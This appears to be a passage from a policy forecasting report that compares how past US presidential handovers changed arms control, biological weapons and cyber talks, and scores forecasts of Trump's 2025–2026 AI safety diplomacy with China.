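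Jimmy Carter tried to win Senator Sam Nunn's support for the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union by raising defence spending. Carter wanted a 3 per cent increase in real terms, but in August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted, but on 12 December he announced about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on the treaty. Nixon had also promised new weapons to win support for his 1972 agreements with Moscow, but he already wanted those weapons.

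In 2010 Barack Obama needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate for New START. His administration had at least thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl, the Republicans' leading voice on the treaty, and raised its promised spending on nuclear modernisation from $80 billion to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl turned against the treaty anyway. Obama kept the money in the package and won over another Republican, Bob Corker, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. George W. Bush's earlier treaty with Russia, which made broadly similar cuts without a new inspection regime, had passed unanimously.

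Kreps and colleagues list fifteen arms agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Congress eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. The researchers say this difference isn't statistically significant, and it could easily be chance, since two failures falling at random would both be Democrats' agreements one time in seven. A third of the Democrats' agreements failed, well below the 61 per cent failure rate that would favour the hawk in the invented example. But that comparison somewhat understates the doves' risk of rejection, since presidents may not sign treaties they expect the Senate to reject.

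The evidence from treaties applies only loosely to AI. No president has yet had to ask the Senate to approve an AI safety agreement with China, so no hawk or dove has had to make concessions to win votes for one. Kreps and colleagues expect that, because of polarisation, Democratic presidents will have to concede more to win endorsements and will be tempted to choose forms of agreement that avoid a vote, as Obama did with the Iran deal.

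### Congress and the 2026 talks

If hawks face less opposition, Democrats should have found Trump's AI talks hard to attack and Republicans should have tolerated them. Many Democrats went further and asked for talks. On 18 September, a week before the White House announced the dialogue, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 Democrats in calling for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Two days after the midterm elections, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the dialogue should continue in the next Congress. He said China's leaders did not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

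This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Democrats had supported AI talks under Biden, so they would presumably have supported the same channel under Kamala Harris. The useful comparison is between how Republicans reacted to Trump's channel and how they would have reacted to an identical one from Harris, which nobody can observe. Biden's Geneva round is a poor substitute because it produced no agreement for Republicans to oppose.

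Democrats pressed Trump over other parts of his dealings with Xi. On 23 September, during a debate over AI export controls, senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the two leaders' meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By then Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. A president loses some of the credibility expected of a hawk when opponents can accuse him of being lenient on chip exports.

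Keeping chips out of the AI talks probably helped more than Trump's reputation did. At a hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead over China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). An incident channel doesn't affect that lead. A deal that loosened chip controls would have threatened it, and would have been a much better test of whether China hawks trust Trump's judgement. Chris McGuire, for one, would probably have opposed such a deal.

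Bessent may have been a more convincing advocate than Trump. He was tough on China over chips, but he also publicly argued for the channel, including in an interview covered in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Nunn similarly combined toughness with advocacy, but he could refuse to endorse Carter's treaty, whereas Bessent was promoting an agreement he had negotiated himself.

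The new chip controls of 16 November were probably not a concession by a dovish president to win hawks' support for the AI talks, although they did toughen policy in an area the talks didn't cover. The administration needed no votes for the dialogue, and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce over chips is enough to explain the timing.

### Credibility without motivation

People who cite Nixon often treat three claims as one, namely that the public believes hawks more, that hawks face less opposition, and that hawks want deals. The models imply the first two, and the experiment supports them. The models don't imply the third, and the invented example assumes the opposite. Goldfien describes a trade-off in which hawks have the credibility to win support for a deal at home, while doves have the motivation to make one.

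A hawk can have some political reason to seek a deal, because a successful one makes him look moderate. But in the Arctic experiment, even the hawk lost support when he first made his offer, and he gained overall only if China responded well. A president might take that risk once he had another reason to want a deal.

In 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's hawkish reputation would help him sell an agreement with North Korea to the public. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, replied that he might be too hawkish to make the concessions it needed. They also expected many Democratic voters to oppose anything Trump did, and other voters to pay little attention. Trump and Kim Jong Un met three times without agreeing on how North Korea would disarm. Their failure is little evidence of how the public would have received a deal,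 but it shows that a hawk's advantage in winning domestic support doesn't help if he can't reach an agreement with the other country.

Goldfien argues that the other leader can supply the missing motivation. A foreign government may prefer to deal with a democratic hawk who can win his country's support for an agreement, and Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" for roughly this reason. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade voters, so he can act freely on dovish preferences. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Goldfien supports this with the cases of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Both pairs made peace, so the cases can illustrate how such a pairing works but can't show how often it fails.

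In their speeches, Trump and Xi fit the pattern on AI, since Trump rejects global rules and Xi calls for them. But Xi was calling for cooperation on AI well before 2026, and his officials treated the Geneva talks with little urgency. Forecasters can misread a foreign leader's stated preferences as easily as a president's.

Trump's scepticism is also mainly about regulating AI, which is different from hawkishness towards China. If he signed a demanding safety agreement, that would suggest the risk had become serious enough to outweigh his dislike of rules. But an incident channel requires so little that a sceptic might sign it whether or not it was useful. If he would sign 90 per cent of useful channels and 85 per cent of useless ones, and half of all possible channels are useful, his signature raises the chance that a channel is useful only from 50 to 51 per cent. His signature would also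 be weak evidence of usefulness if he signed mainly to please Xi or protect the trade truce.

In January 2025, the Nixon argument gave forecasters little reason to think Trump more likely than Harris to set up an incident channel. Neither would have needed Senate approval, and Harris would probably have been keener. The argument would matter more for a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American AI companies, because the Senate would have to approve it. Trump would be much less likely than a Democrat to propose such a treaty, but if he did, the Senate would be more likely to approve it than one proposed by a Democrat.

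## Arms control, biological weapons and cyber talks across earlier changes of president

The United States began talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, and the presidency has changed hands ten times since. For these older talks, and for those on biological weapons and cyber theft, forecasters can compare what each new administration had said and whom it appointed with what it changed in the negotiations and what the talks produced.

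### Carter and the Vladivostok ceilings

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting deeper nuclear cuts than his predecessors had negotiated, and in his inaugural address he called the elimination of all nuclear weapons the ultimate goal. He inherited an unfinished treaty, SALT II, whose outline Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had settled at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of these could carry several warheads aimed at different targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators still disagreed about cruise missiles and about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber should count towards the limit.

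When Ford replaced Richard Nixon, he accepted the existing American negotiating position, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Carter instead spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of the proposals from Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford. He chose Paul Warnke, a critic of the arms race, as chief negotiator, and forty senators voted against Warnke's appointment.

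On 21 March 1977, Cyrus Vance, the new secretary of state, described to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, two offers he expected to take to Moscow a week later. The comprehensive offer would lower the ceiling to 2,000 missiles and bombers, halve the Soviet force of about 300 heavy missiles, and ban mobile intercontinental missiles. The fallback would keep the Vladivostok numbers and postpone the arguments over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Dobrynin (1977), in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, recorded his reply that neither offer gave a real basis for agreement. When Vance said that the new administration did not feel completely committed to the old one's approach, Dobrynin answered that Moscow was dealing with the government of the United States. He added that international agreements would rest on a weaker basis if every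 new administration reopened its predecessor's agreements.

The Soviet Union would also have had to give up more. The United States had about 2,150 missiles and bombers, so it would have had to remove about 150 to meet Carter's ceiling of 2,000. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* later estimated that Moscow would need to remove about 300 to get down to 2,250, which implies about 550 to reach 2,000. Vance conceded to Dobrynin that this cut would burden the Soviets more, but argued that the limit on multiple warheads would burden the Americans more.

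Brezhnev refused both offers on 30 March. Vance wrote in his memoirs that he had expected objections and perhaps a counterproposal, and that the "vehemence and finality" of the refusal angered him (quoted in Office of the Historian, *January–May 1977*). That afternoon Carter told reporters that he intended to stay firm and was in no hurry (Carter, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, 1977). A White House memorandum of 11 April still favoured the comprehensive approach (*SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow*, 1977).

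By then Moscow was ready to state its terms. According to *Memorandum From Robert Hunter of the National Security Council Staff*, Dobrynin told Carter that SALT II should keep the Vladivostok levels and leave reductions to the next treaty, though each side could describe the deal as it liked. At Geneva in May, Vance suggested splitting the subject into a treaty, a short interim agreement and a statement of principles for later talks. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that three documents had suddenly appeared instead of one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. But the package Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 did have three parts, with a protocol in place of the interim agreement.

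The SALT II treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Carter had sought a cut of 400 from the Vladivostok ceiling and got 150. The Soviets kept all their heavy missiles and agreed only not to build more launchers for them, and the ban on deploying mobile missiles would have lasted two and a half years. Predicting the final ceiling from Carter's proposal would have given an error of 250, compared with 150 for assuming that the Vladivostok ceiling would stand.

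Carter's stated preferences predicted the American offer very well but the treaty rather poorly. Dobrynin later wrote that Carter had given up an agreement within reach to pursue a better one. This is a little unfair, because Carter's fallback offer was close to the Vladivostok terms and Brezhnev refused that too. The two governments also disagreed about what they had settled at Vladivostok in 1974. The text restricted "air-launched missiles", which the Soviets took to include cruise missiles and Kissinger took to mean only ballistic missiles. Even a president who wanted only continuity would have had to resolve that disagreement.

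### Reagan and the zero option

Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980, and his appointments suggested he meant it. The Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group, had led the opposition to Carter's arms control efforts. By November 1981, 32 of its members, including Reagan, were in the administration, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. One of them, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle, told the press he did not believe treaties with the Russians would produce a safer world.

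In December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Until then, a forecast that Reagan's administration would sign no nuclear arms treaty with Moscow would have been right for almost seven years.

Reagan also kept to SALT II, a treaty he had campaigned against. He never asked the Senate to approve it, but in May 1982 he said he would do nothing to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. He maintained that policy even after accusing the Soviets of violations. The United States observed the treaty's limits until the end of 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I*. The treaty would have expired a year earlier.

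Reagan changed the goal of negotiations from limiting weapons to reducing them, and renamed the talks on long-range weapons to match. In November 1981 he proposed that the United States cancel its planned deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had. Perle and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger championed this "zero option". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, opposed it because he thought the Soviets would never accept it, and many people outside the government suspected it was meant to be rejected. The Soviets did reject it, and they walked out of the talks in late 1983 when the American missiles arrived.

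Haig left in the summer of 1982, and people often credit his successor, George Shultz, with turning Reagan towards negotiation. Official records partly support this. Shultz struggled with the NSC for access to the president until June 1983, when he secured regular weekly meetings, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union, January 1983–March 1985*. Jack Matlock, who became the NSC's main adviser on the Soviet Union, shared Shultz's approach, while Weinberger continued to argue that negotiating was futile. Shultz still met Gromyko in September 1983, days after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, and in January 1985 they agreed to open new talks.

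But Haig had also wanted to negotiate, and was more willing than Reagan to compromise on numbers. Replacing him with Shultz improved contact with Moscow but did not change the American demand, which was still zero in 1987. Reagan already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons before Shultz took office, and Shultz tried to talk him out of some of the consequences of that wish.

Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 did not immediately change American policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume V, Soviet Union, March 1985–October 1986*. Reagan's administration was still following an agenda he had approved in January 1983. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, as the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal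 in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) documents.

The Soviet position changed most. Until early 1987, Moscow would agree to remove intermediate-range missiles only if the deal also limited Reagan's missile defence programme, and Reagan would not accept limits on it. On 26 February the Politburo decided to separate the two issues. In April Gorbachev offered to include shorter-range missiles and to accept stricter inspections than the Americans had prepared for. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

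The same collection contains a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote the day before the Politburo met. His main argument for separating the subjects was about politics in Washington. He thought that the right dominated the administration and that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, so Moscow would get an agreement before Reagan's term ended only if it made a large new offer. Hawkish American appointees may thus have helped to bring about a treaty by convincing Moscow that smaller concessions would not work.

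Reagan's admirers argue instead that his military build-up forced the Soviets to bargain. This view has some support, because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes and Soviet leaders badly wanted them gone. The missiles explain why Moscow wanted a deal, but they had arrived over three years before it moved in February 1987. Yakovlev's memorandum is better evidence of why it moved then.

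Departures from the Pentagon do not explain the timing. Perle stayed until 8 May 1987, according to the Office of the Historian, and Weinberger until November, so both were in office when the Soviets made their main concessions. Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. Weinberger still endorsed the treaty, which he said he had originally proposed. Perle was less happy with it, although the idea had been his. In February 1988 he and four colleagues published a study of the treaty's flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foes of INF Treaty Cite Flaws, Say Pact Needs Renegotiation*. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, a margin consistent with the argument about hawks and credibility.

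How well Reagan's stated preferences predicted the 1987 INF Treaty depends on which ones are counted. His campaign pointed to no agreement, but his 1981 proposal described the treaty's central bargain. Few specialists took the proposal literally, since it seemed certain to fail. When an offer seems certain to fail, a forecaster should still ask what the government making it would do if the other side accepted.

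### Bush in 2001

Forecasts based on policy preferences were much more accurate under George W. Bush. In a September 1999 campaign speech, he said he would ask Russia to amend the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and would withdraw if Russia refused. He then appointed people who agreed with him. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was the treaty's most outspoken opponent in the administration, according to the Arms Control Association, and Secretary of State Colin Powell was thought the least supportive of leaving it.

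Within four months of taking office, Bush was describing a missile defence programme that would probably require withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Rusten, 2010, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*). On 13 December 2001, after months of discussion with Vladimir Putin, he gave the required notice and said that America had to move beyond the treaty (Bush, 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* (Kile, 2002) describes the announcement as widely expected.

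Putin had said that Russia would amend the ABM Treaty to allow American tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Decision to Withdraw From the ABM Treaty*. Bush might therefore have carried out much of his programme while keeping the treaty for a time. He did not need to pursue this option, because he could withdraw on six months' notice without anyone else's consent.

Bush had less control over the nuclear cuts he announced at about the same time, because they also depended on Russia. He would have been content for each country to reduce its arsenal without a formal agreement, but Putin wanted a signed document. Bush gave way, and in May 2002 they signed a treaty of about two pages limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads.

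Bush also rejected a biological weapons protocol that year. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspectors, and since 1995 its members had been negotiating a protocol that would require governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the text, even with changes.

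In public, this was a new president overturning his predecessor's policy. Bill Clinton had called for an international inspection system in his 1998 State of the Union address. Inside his government, however, the Pentagon worried about visitors to its biodefence laboratories, and the Commerce Department worried about the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. American negotiators spent much of the Clinton years trying to limit inspection visits. Mahley was one of them, and he carried these doubts into the next administration.

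John Bolton, a long-standing critic of international agreements, seems to have played a smaller part in the rejection than people often suppose. When he became under secretary of state for arms control in May 2001, a review under Mahley had apparently already come out against the text. His influence is clearer at a conference of the convention's members that November, where he accused Iraq, North Korea and other countries by name of pursuing biological weapons. On the last day, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. European allies had no warning, and the members had to suspend the conference for a year.

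If Al Gore had become president, the United States would probably have kept negotiating, but it might well have signed nothing. This is more plausible given what happened under Barack Obama, who was as friendly to arms control as any recent president. In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state in his administration, told the convention's members that Washington would not seek to revive the protocol talks. Bush's stated preferences and Bolton's appointment help explain why the United States left the talks, but the objections inside Clinton's departments would have been a better guide to whether a protocol would come into force.

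### The cyber theft promise and a downgraded office

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi is closer to the AI talks in both subject and legal form. Both men promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage, but the promise did not cover ordinary espionage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for cases that lower officials could not resolve. The agreement was a political commitment, and each government announced it in its own words.

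The United States had put pressure on China before Xi's visit. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before the visit American officials signaled that sanctions were ready.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 a month to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun in 2014, and Xi was reorganising his military at the time, so the promise can't have caused all of it. Some of the hacking probably also moved to more skilful groups that were harder to detect.

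In October 2017, American and Chinese officials said that they would continue to carry out the commitments in Obama's 2015 cyber deal and keep the hotline. They met under the dialogue on law enforcement and cyber security, one of four that Donald Trump and Xi had set up that April. A forecaster might reasonably have expected Trump to denounce the deal early that year, because throughout his campaign he had accused China of stealing American trade secrets and had promised to punish it.

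The two governments do not seem to have held a second round. In 2018 the trade war began, American officials said that China was violating its 2015 commitment, and in December the Justice Department charged two more alleged hackers. Two cabinet secretaries cited the commitment when they condemned China. Trump's officials therefore continued to hold China to the commitment after they had stopped the meetings that went with it. Trump's stated preferences predicted the relationship in late 2018 but not in 2017.

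Hillary Clinton created the State Department's cyber office in 2011 under a coordinator, Christopher Painter, who reported to her. In May 2017 Trump signed an order on cyber security that required the State Department to write a strategy for international cooperation. Painter left that July. In August Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told Congress that he would close the separate office and move its work into the department's economic bureau.

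Trump's statements on cyber security suggested the opposite, so nobody could have predicted this from them. The post was one of dozens of special envoy and coordinator positions that Tillerson was trying to abolish. Members of both parties objected, and the House passed a bill in January 2018 to restore a senior cyber post. Trump's next secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, approved a new cyber security bureau in January 2021, two weeks before leaving office. Joe Biden's officials chose a different design and opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. Congress wrote it into law that December.

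Closing the office left the United States without a senior cyber diplomat for about five years, but the China dialogue, led by the Justice and Homeland Security departments, continued. Cabinet officials reaffirmed the promise to China in October 2017, although the State Department's actions two months earlier, taken alone, would have suggested that American cyber diplomacy was over.

### Where stated preferences predicted the outcome

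The following table scores the preference-based forecast and the continuity forecast for each decision.

| Decision | What the new team had said | What happened | Preference-based forecast | Continuity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's offer, 1977 | Deep cuts | Vance offered them | Right | Wrong |
| SALT II ceilings, 1979 | Deep cuts | Slightly below Vladivostok | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
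| SALT II limits under Reagan | The treaty was a bad one | He observed them until the end of 1986 | Wrong for six years | Right for six years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Distrust of arms control, then the zero option | Both sides scrapped the missiles | Wrong from the campaign, right from the 1981 offer | Right about negotiating, wrong about the result |
| ABM Treaty, 2001 | Amend it or leave | Bush left | Right | Wrong |
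| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | General dislike of such agreements | Bush rejected it and tried to end the talks | Right | Wrong about the talks, perhaps right that no protocol would follow |
| China cyber promise, 2017–18 | Punish China for theft | Reaffirmed, then used against China | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
| State's cyber office, 2017 | A strategy for cooperation | Tillerson downgraded it | Wrong | Wrong |

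Stated preferences predicted events best when Washington could act alone, by making an offer, leaving a treaty or rejecting a text. They predicted the results of negotiations less well, because those also depended on what Brezhnev, Gorbachev and Putin wanted. Trump's first year with China fits this pattern less well, since he could have denounced the cyber promise on his own but chose not to.

The 2025 handover follows the pattern fairly closely. The United States let the Geneva talks lapse, refused the Paris text and voted against the UN's scientific panel. Each step required only an American decision and fit the new administration's preferences, whereas the incident channel also required China's cooperation.

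Two exceptions in the table should worry a forecaster. Reagan could have abandoned the SALT II limits on any day of his presidency, but for several years they constrained the United States little, because it had few plans to exceed them. A policy can survive under a president who dislikes it if it imposes few constraints. Tillerson could downgrade the cyber office on his own, and he did so in a departmental reorganisation whose aim had nothing to do with cyber diplomacy. Such a reorganisation can end a policy that the president has just endorsed.

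The table can't show how often either kind of forecast is right, because its cases are famous partly for being surprising or abrupt. Historians write books about a president who withdraws from a treaty or a hawk who signs one. They write much less about Ford accepting Nixon's position in 1974, which gets one sentence in the official history's preface. George H. W. Bush paused Reagan's talks on long-range weapons for a review in 1989, then resumed them and signed the treaty in 1991. Clinton inherited a second treaty, which Bush had signed seventeen days before leaving office, and persuaded the Senate to approve it. Adding these three handovers would considerably improve the continuity forecast's score.

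Readers who rely on well-known cases will also overestimate how often sceptical presidents change course. Reagan attracts attention because he eventually signed an arms control treaty, and an equally sceptical president who signed nothing would attract less.

### Warning channels

The channels that Washington and Moscow set up to warn each other of accidents are among the clearest examples of quiet continuity between administrations, and they are the closest precedents for the AI incident channel.

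In September 1971, under Nixon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also covers unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. It designates the existing hotline between Washington and Moscow for urgent messages. Unlike the September 2026 texts on AI, it gives duty officers a threshold for notification, though the wording leaves room for judgement.

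Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, blocking and occasionally hitting one another. The agreement prohibits mock attacks on the other side's ships, sets signals for dangerous manoeuvres, and routes complaints through naval attachés instead of foreign ministries. The two navies meet every year to review incidents. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, a dispute over the visit's social events delayed the meeting by months, but the navies still held it.

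The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted since the early 1980s, came last. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in September 1987. Each government opened a centre staffed around the clock to exchange messages, beginning with the notices of missile launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. The governments also used the centres to send the notices and data required by later arms treaties. In 2013 Obama and Putin added messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Obama's officials used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

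One part of this system goes back to Carter's failure in Moscow. The deep cuts dominated the news in 1977, but on the day Brezhnev refused them, Carter also announced eight joint study groups, including one on giving each other perhaps 24 hours' notice of missile tests. Within two weeks his officials were preparing a memorandum for the Soviets on test notices. SALT II required notice of certain test launches, and in May 1988 Reagan's administration signed a separate agreement requiring at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices.

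| Channel | What triggers a message | Who runs it | How it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents and unexplained warnings that could risk war | The two governments, by hotline | No expiry date |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous conduct by ships and aircraft | The two navies | Renews itself every three years |
| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Missile launches, and later treaty notices | Permanent staff in both capitals | No expiry date |
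| US-China cyber hotline, 2015 | Disputes over cybercrime cases | Law enforcement and security ministries | Officials must choose to keep using it |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Undefined | Nobody named in public | Officials must first set it up |

Legal form matters less here than what an agreement prevents. The ABM Treaty went to the Senate, but George W. Bush still withdrew from it because it blocked a missile defence programme he wanted. None of the three Moscow channels went to the Senate as a treaty, but no president has wanted to launch test missiles without warning Moscow.

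The older channels were inexpensive and harmless, but they also had permanent staff, as the AI testing network does. Naval officers and State Department watch officers send messages routinely as well as in crises, which keeps the equipment working and gives each side practice in reading the other. The 2015 cyber hotline was for exceptional cases, so officials could stop using it without anyone noticing. It seems to have fallen out of use even though it was also inexpensive and harmless, so those qualities alone don't explain why a channel lasts.

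Automatic renewal can make a diplomatic channel much more likely to survive changes of president. If each new president had to decide whether to revive a channel, and had a 70 per cent chance of doing so, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten changes of president. If the channel instead continued unless a president cancelled it, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, its chance of surviving would be about 60 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a low chance of cancellation is plausible because few new administrations have time in their first months to look for working arrangements to cancel.

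These reasons come from channels that survived, so they may overstate the importance of features that failed channels also had. The clearest failures involve China. In 1998 the American and Chinese militaries signed a maritime safety agreement that provided for regular meetings and was loosely modelled on Incidents at Sea. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

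The Soviet navy valued its annual meeting with the US Navy partly because it treated the two fleets as equals. Chinese officers have been more suspicious of rules for military encounters, which they think make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and Beijing has often suspended military talks to show displeasure. The US president did not change during the 2022 suspension, and permanent staff in Washington could not have prevented it.

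## How forecasts made at the 2025 handover turned out, and the next handover in 2029

Between November 2024 and February 2025, researchers and commentators published forecasts of what Donald Trump would do about AI safety abroad. They had little evidence besides his platform, his first-term orders and his early appointments. Six of the forecasts are specific enough to check. Most predicted less international cooperation and tighter limits on chip sales to China, and none predicted an agreement with China on AI incidents.

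### What forecasters expected

The earliest forecast came two days after the election, in the Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). The advocacy group expected Trump to "radically scale back" federal work on best practices for AI companies. It warned that repealing Biden's order could "disrupt or even eliminate" the AI Safety Institute's testing of models before release. Trump repealed the order, but the testing continued.

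The group also expected American states and foreign governments to regulate faster in response. It was right about the states. In *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, Curi (2026) reported more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, 24 per cent more than a year earlier. The EU at first did the opposite, dropping some draft technology rules in February 2025 after heavy lobbying, according to the news site Context.

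Haven, writing on 20 November 2024, called the testing network's position "precarious". Much of her forecast depended on Elon Musk, who had long worried about catastrophic AI risks. She wrote that his likely influence on Trump's AI policy "cannot be overstated", and suggested that the network could keep American support by putting existential risk first. Her method was sensible, since advisers do affect policy, but Musk left the government in May 2025, four months into Trump's term, and fell out with him within days. The United States stayed in the network anyway, though the members removed "safety" from its name.

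*What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, made the most accurate forecast about institutions. It said the American institute's position "appears secure" and the network "may remain functional". Its main argument was that if the American institute stopped testing American models, institutes in Britain, the EU and Singapore might test them instead, which an "America First" president would presumably dislike. This argument did not depend on anything Trump had said about safety.

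The same commentary said export controls on China were "likely to gain momentum", and Just Security expected Trump to expand Biden's controls and close the gaps in them. A year later he agreed to let China buy the H200, but he tightened other controls in November 2026, so the forecast was partly right after almost two years. Just Security also called the Paris summit a "litmus test" of whether Trump would pursue limited cooperation with China on AI governance. In February 2025, the summit's outcome suggested that he would not.

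Four days before Vance spoke in Paris, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described an American "lack of interest in international cooperation". It suggested the administration might wind down the AI Safety Institute, leaving "a vacuum in global AI safety leadership" that Britain and the EU could fill. This fear was reasonable, since the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left two days before the paper was published. Britain later took over coordination of the testing network, but the American institute survived, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris text.

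After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a Cambridge research institute on technological risk, told Context that he expected the administration to favour "minimal domestic and international regulation on AI". This forecast has proved more accurate than the others. It is also the only one solely about regulation, the part of Trump's position that changed least.

### Ten outcomes and two deadlines

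The table below lists ten yes-or-no questions on the main subjects of these forecasts and a few related ones. The preference-based forecast is the answer that someone familiar with Trump's platform, his January 2025 order and his record on China and international bodies would probably have given just before the Paris summit. The continuity forecast assumes that Trump would do what Biden had done. A forecast counts as a hit if its answer was correct at the deadline, with no partial credit.

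| Track | Had this happened? | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 | Preference-based forecast | Continuity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Trump's officials held AI safety talks with China | No | Yes | No: hit, then miss | Yes: miss, then hit |
| China | The two governments agreed on a new step to reduce AI risk | No | Yes | No: hit, then miss | Yes: miss, then hit |
| China | They signed a treaty controlling AI development | No | No | No: hit both times | No: hit both times |
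| China | Washington agreed to sell China stronger chips than Biden had allowed | Yes | Yes | No: miss both times | No: miss both times |
| Testing | The AI Safety Institute closed | No | No | Yes: miss both times | No: hit both times |
| Testing | The United States left the testing network | No | No | Yes: miss both times | No: hit both times |
| Multilateral | The United States refused an AI summit's declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes: hit both times | No: miss both times |
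| Multilateral | The United States endorsed an AI summit's declaration | No | Yes | No: hit, then miss | Yes: miss, then hit |
| Multilateral | The United States rejected UN efforts to govern AI | Yes | Yes | Yes: hit both times | No: miss both times |
| Multilateral | Trump rescinded NSM-25, with its strategy on international norms | No | Yes | Yes: miss, then hit | No: hit, then miss |
| **Hits** | | | | **6, then 4** | **4, then 6** |

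The preference-based forecast wins six to four if scoring stops in December 2025, but loses six to four if it stops a year later. The change comes entirely from the talks with China. On the multilateral track, the forecast was right on three of four questions at both deadlines, although not the same three. On the testing track, it was wrong at both deadlines.

Small changes to the table would also affect the result. The first two questions are nearly the same, since governments that talk will usually announce something, and merging them would reduce the margin to a single hit at each deadline. The preference-based forecast about the institute's closure is also arguable. Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order suggested that he might close the institute, but Carnegie predicted the opposite from his "America First" preferences. If the preference-based forecast had followed Carnegie, it would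 have scored seven at the first deadline and five at the second.

### Two probabilities

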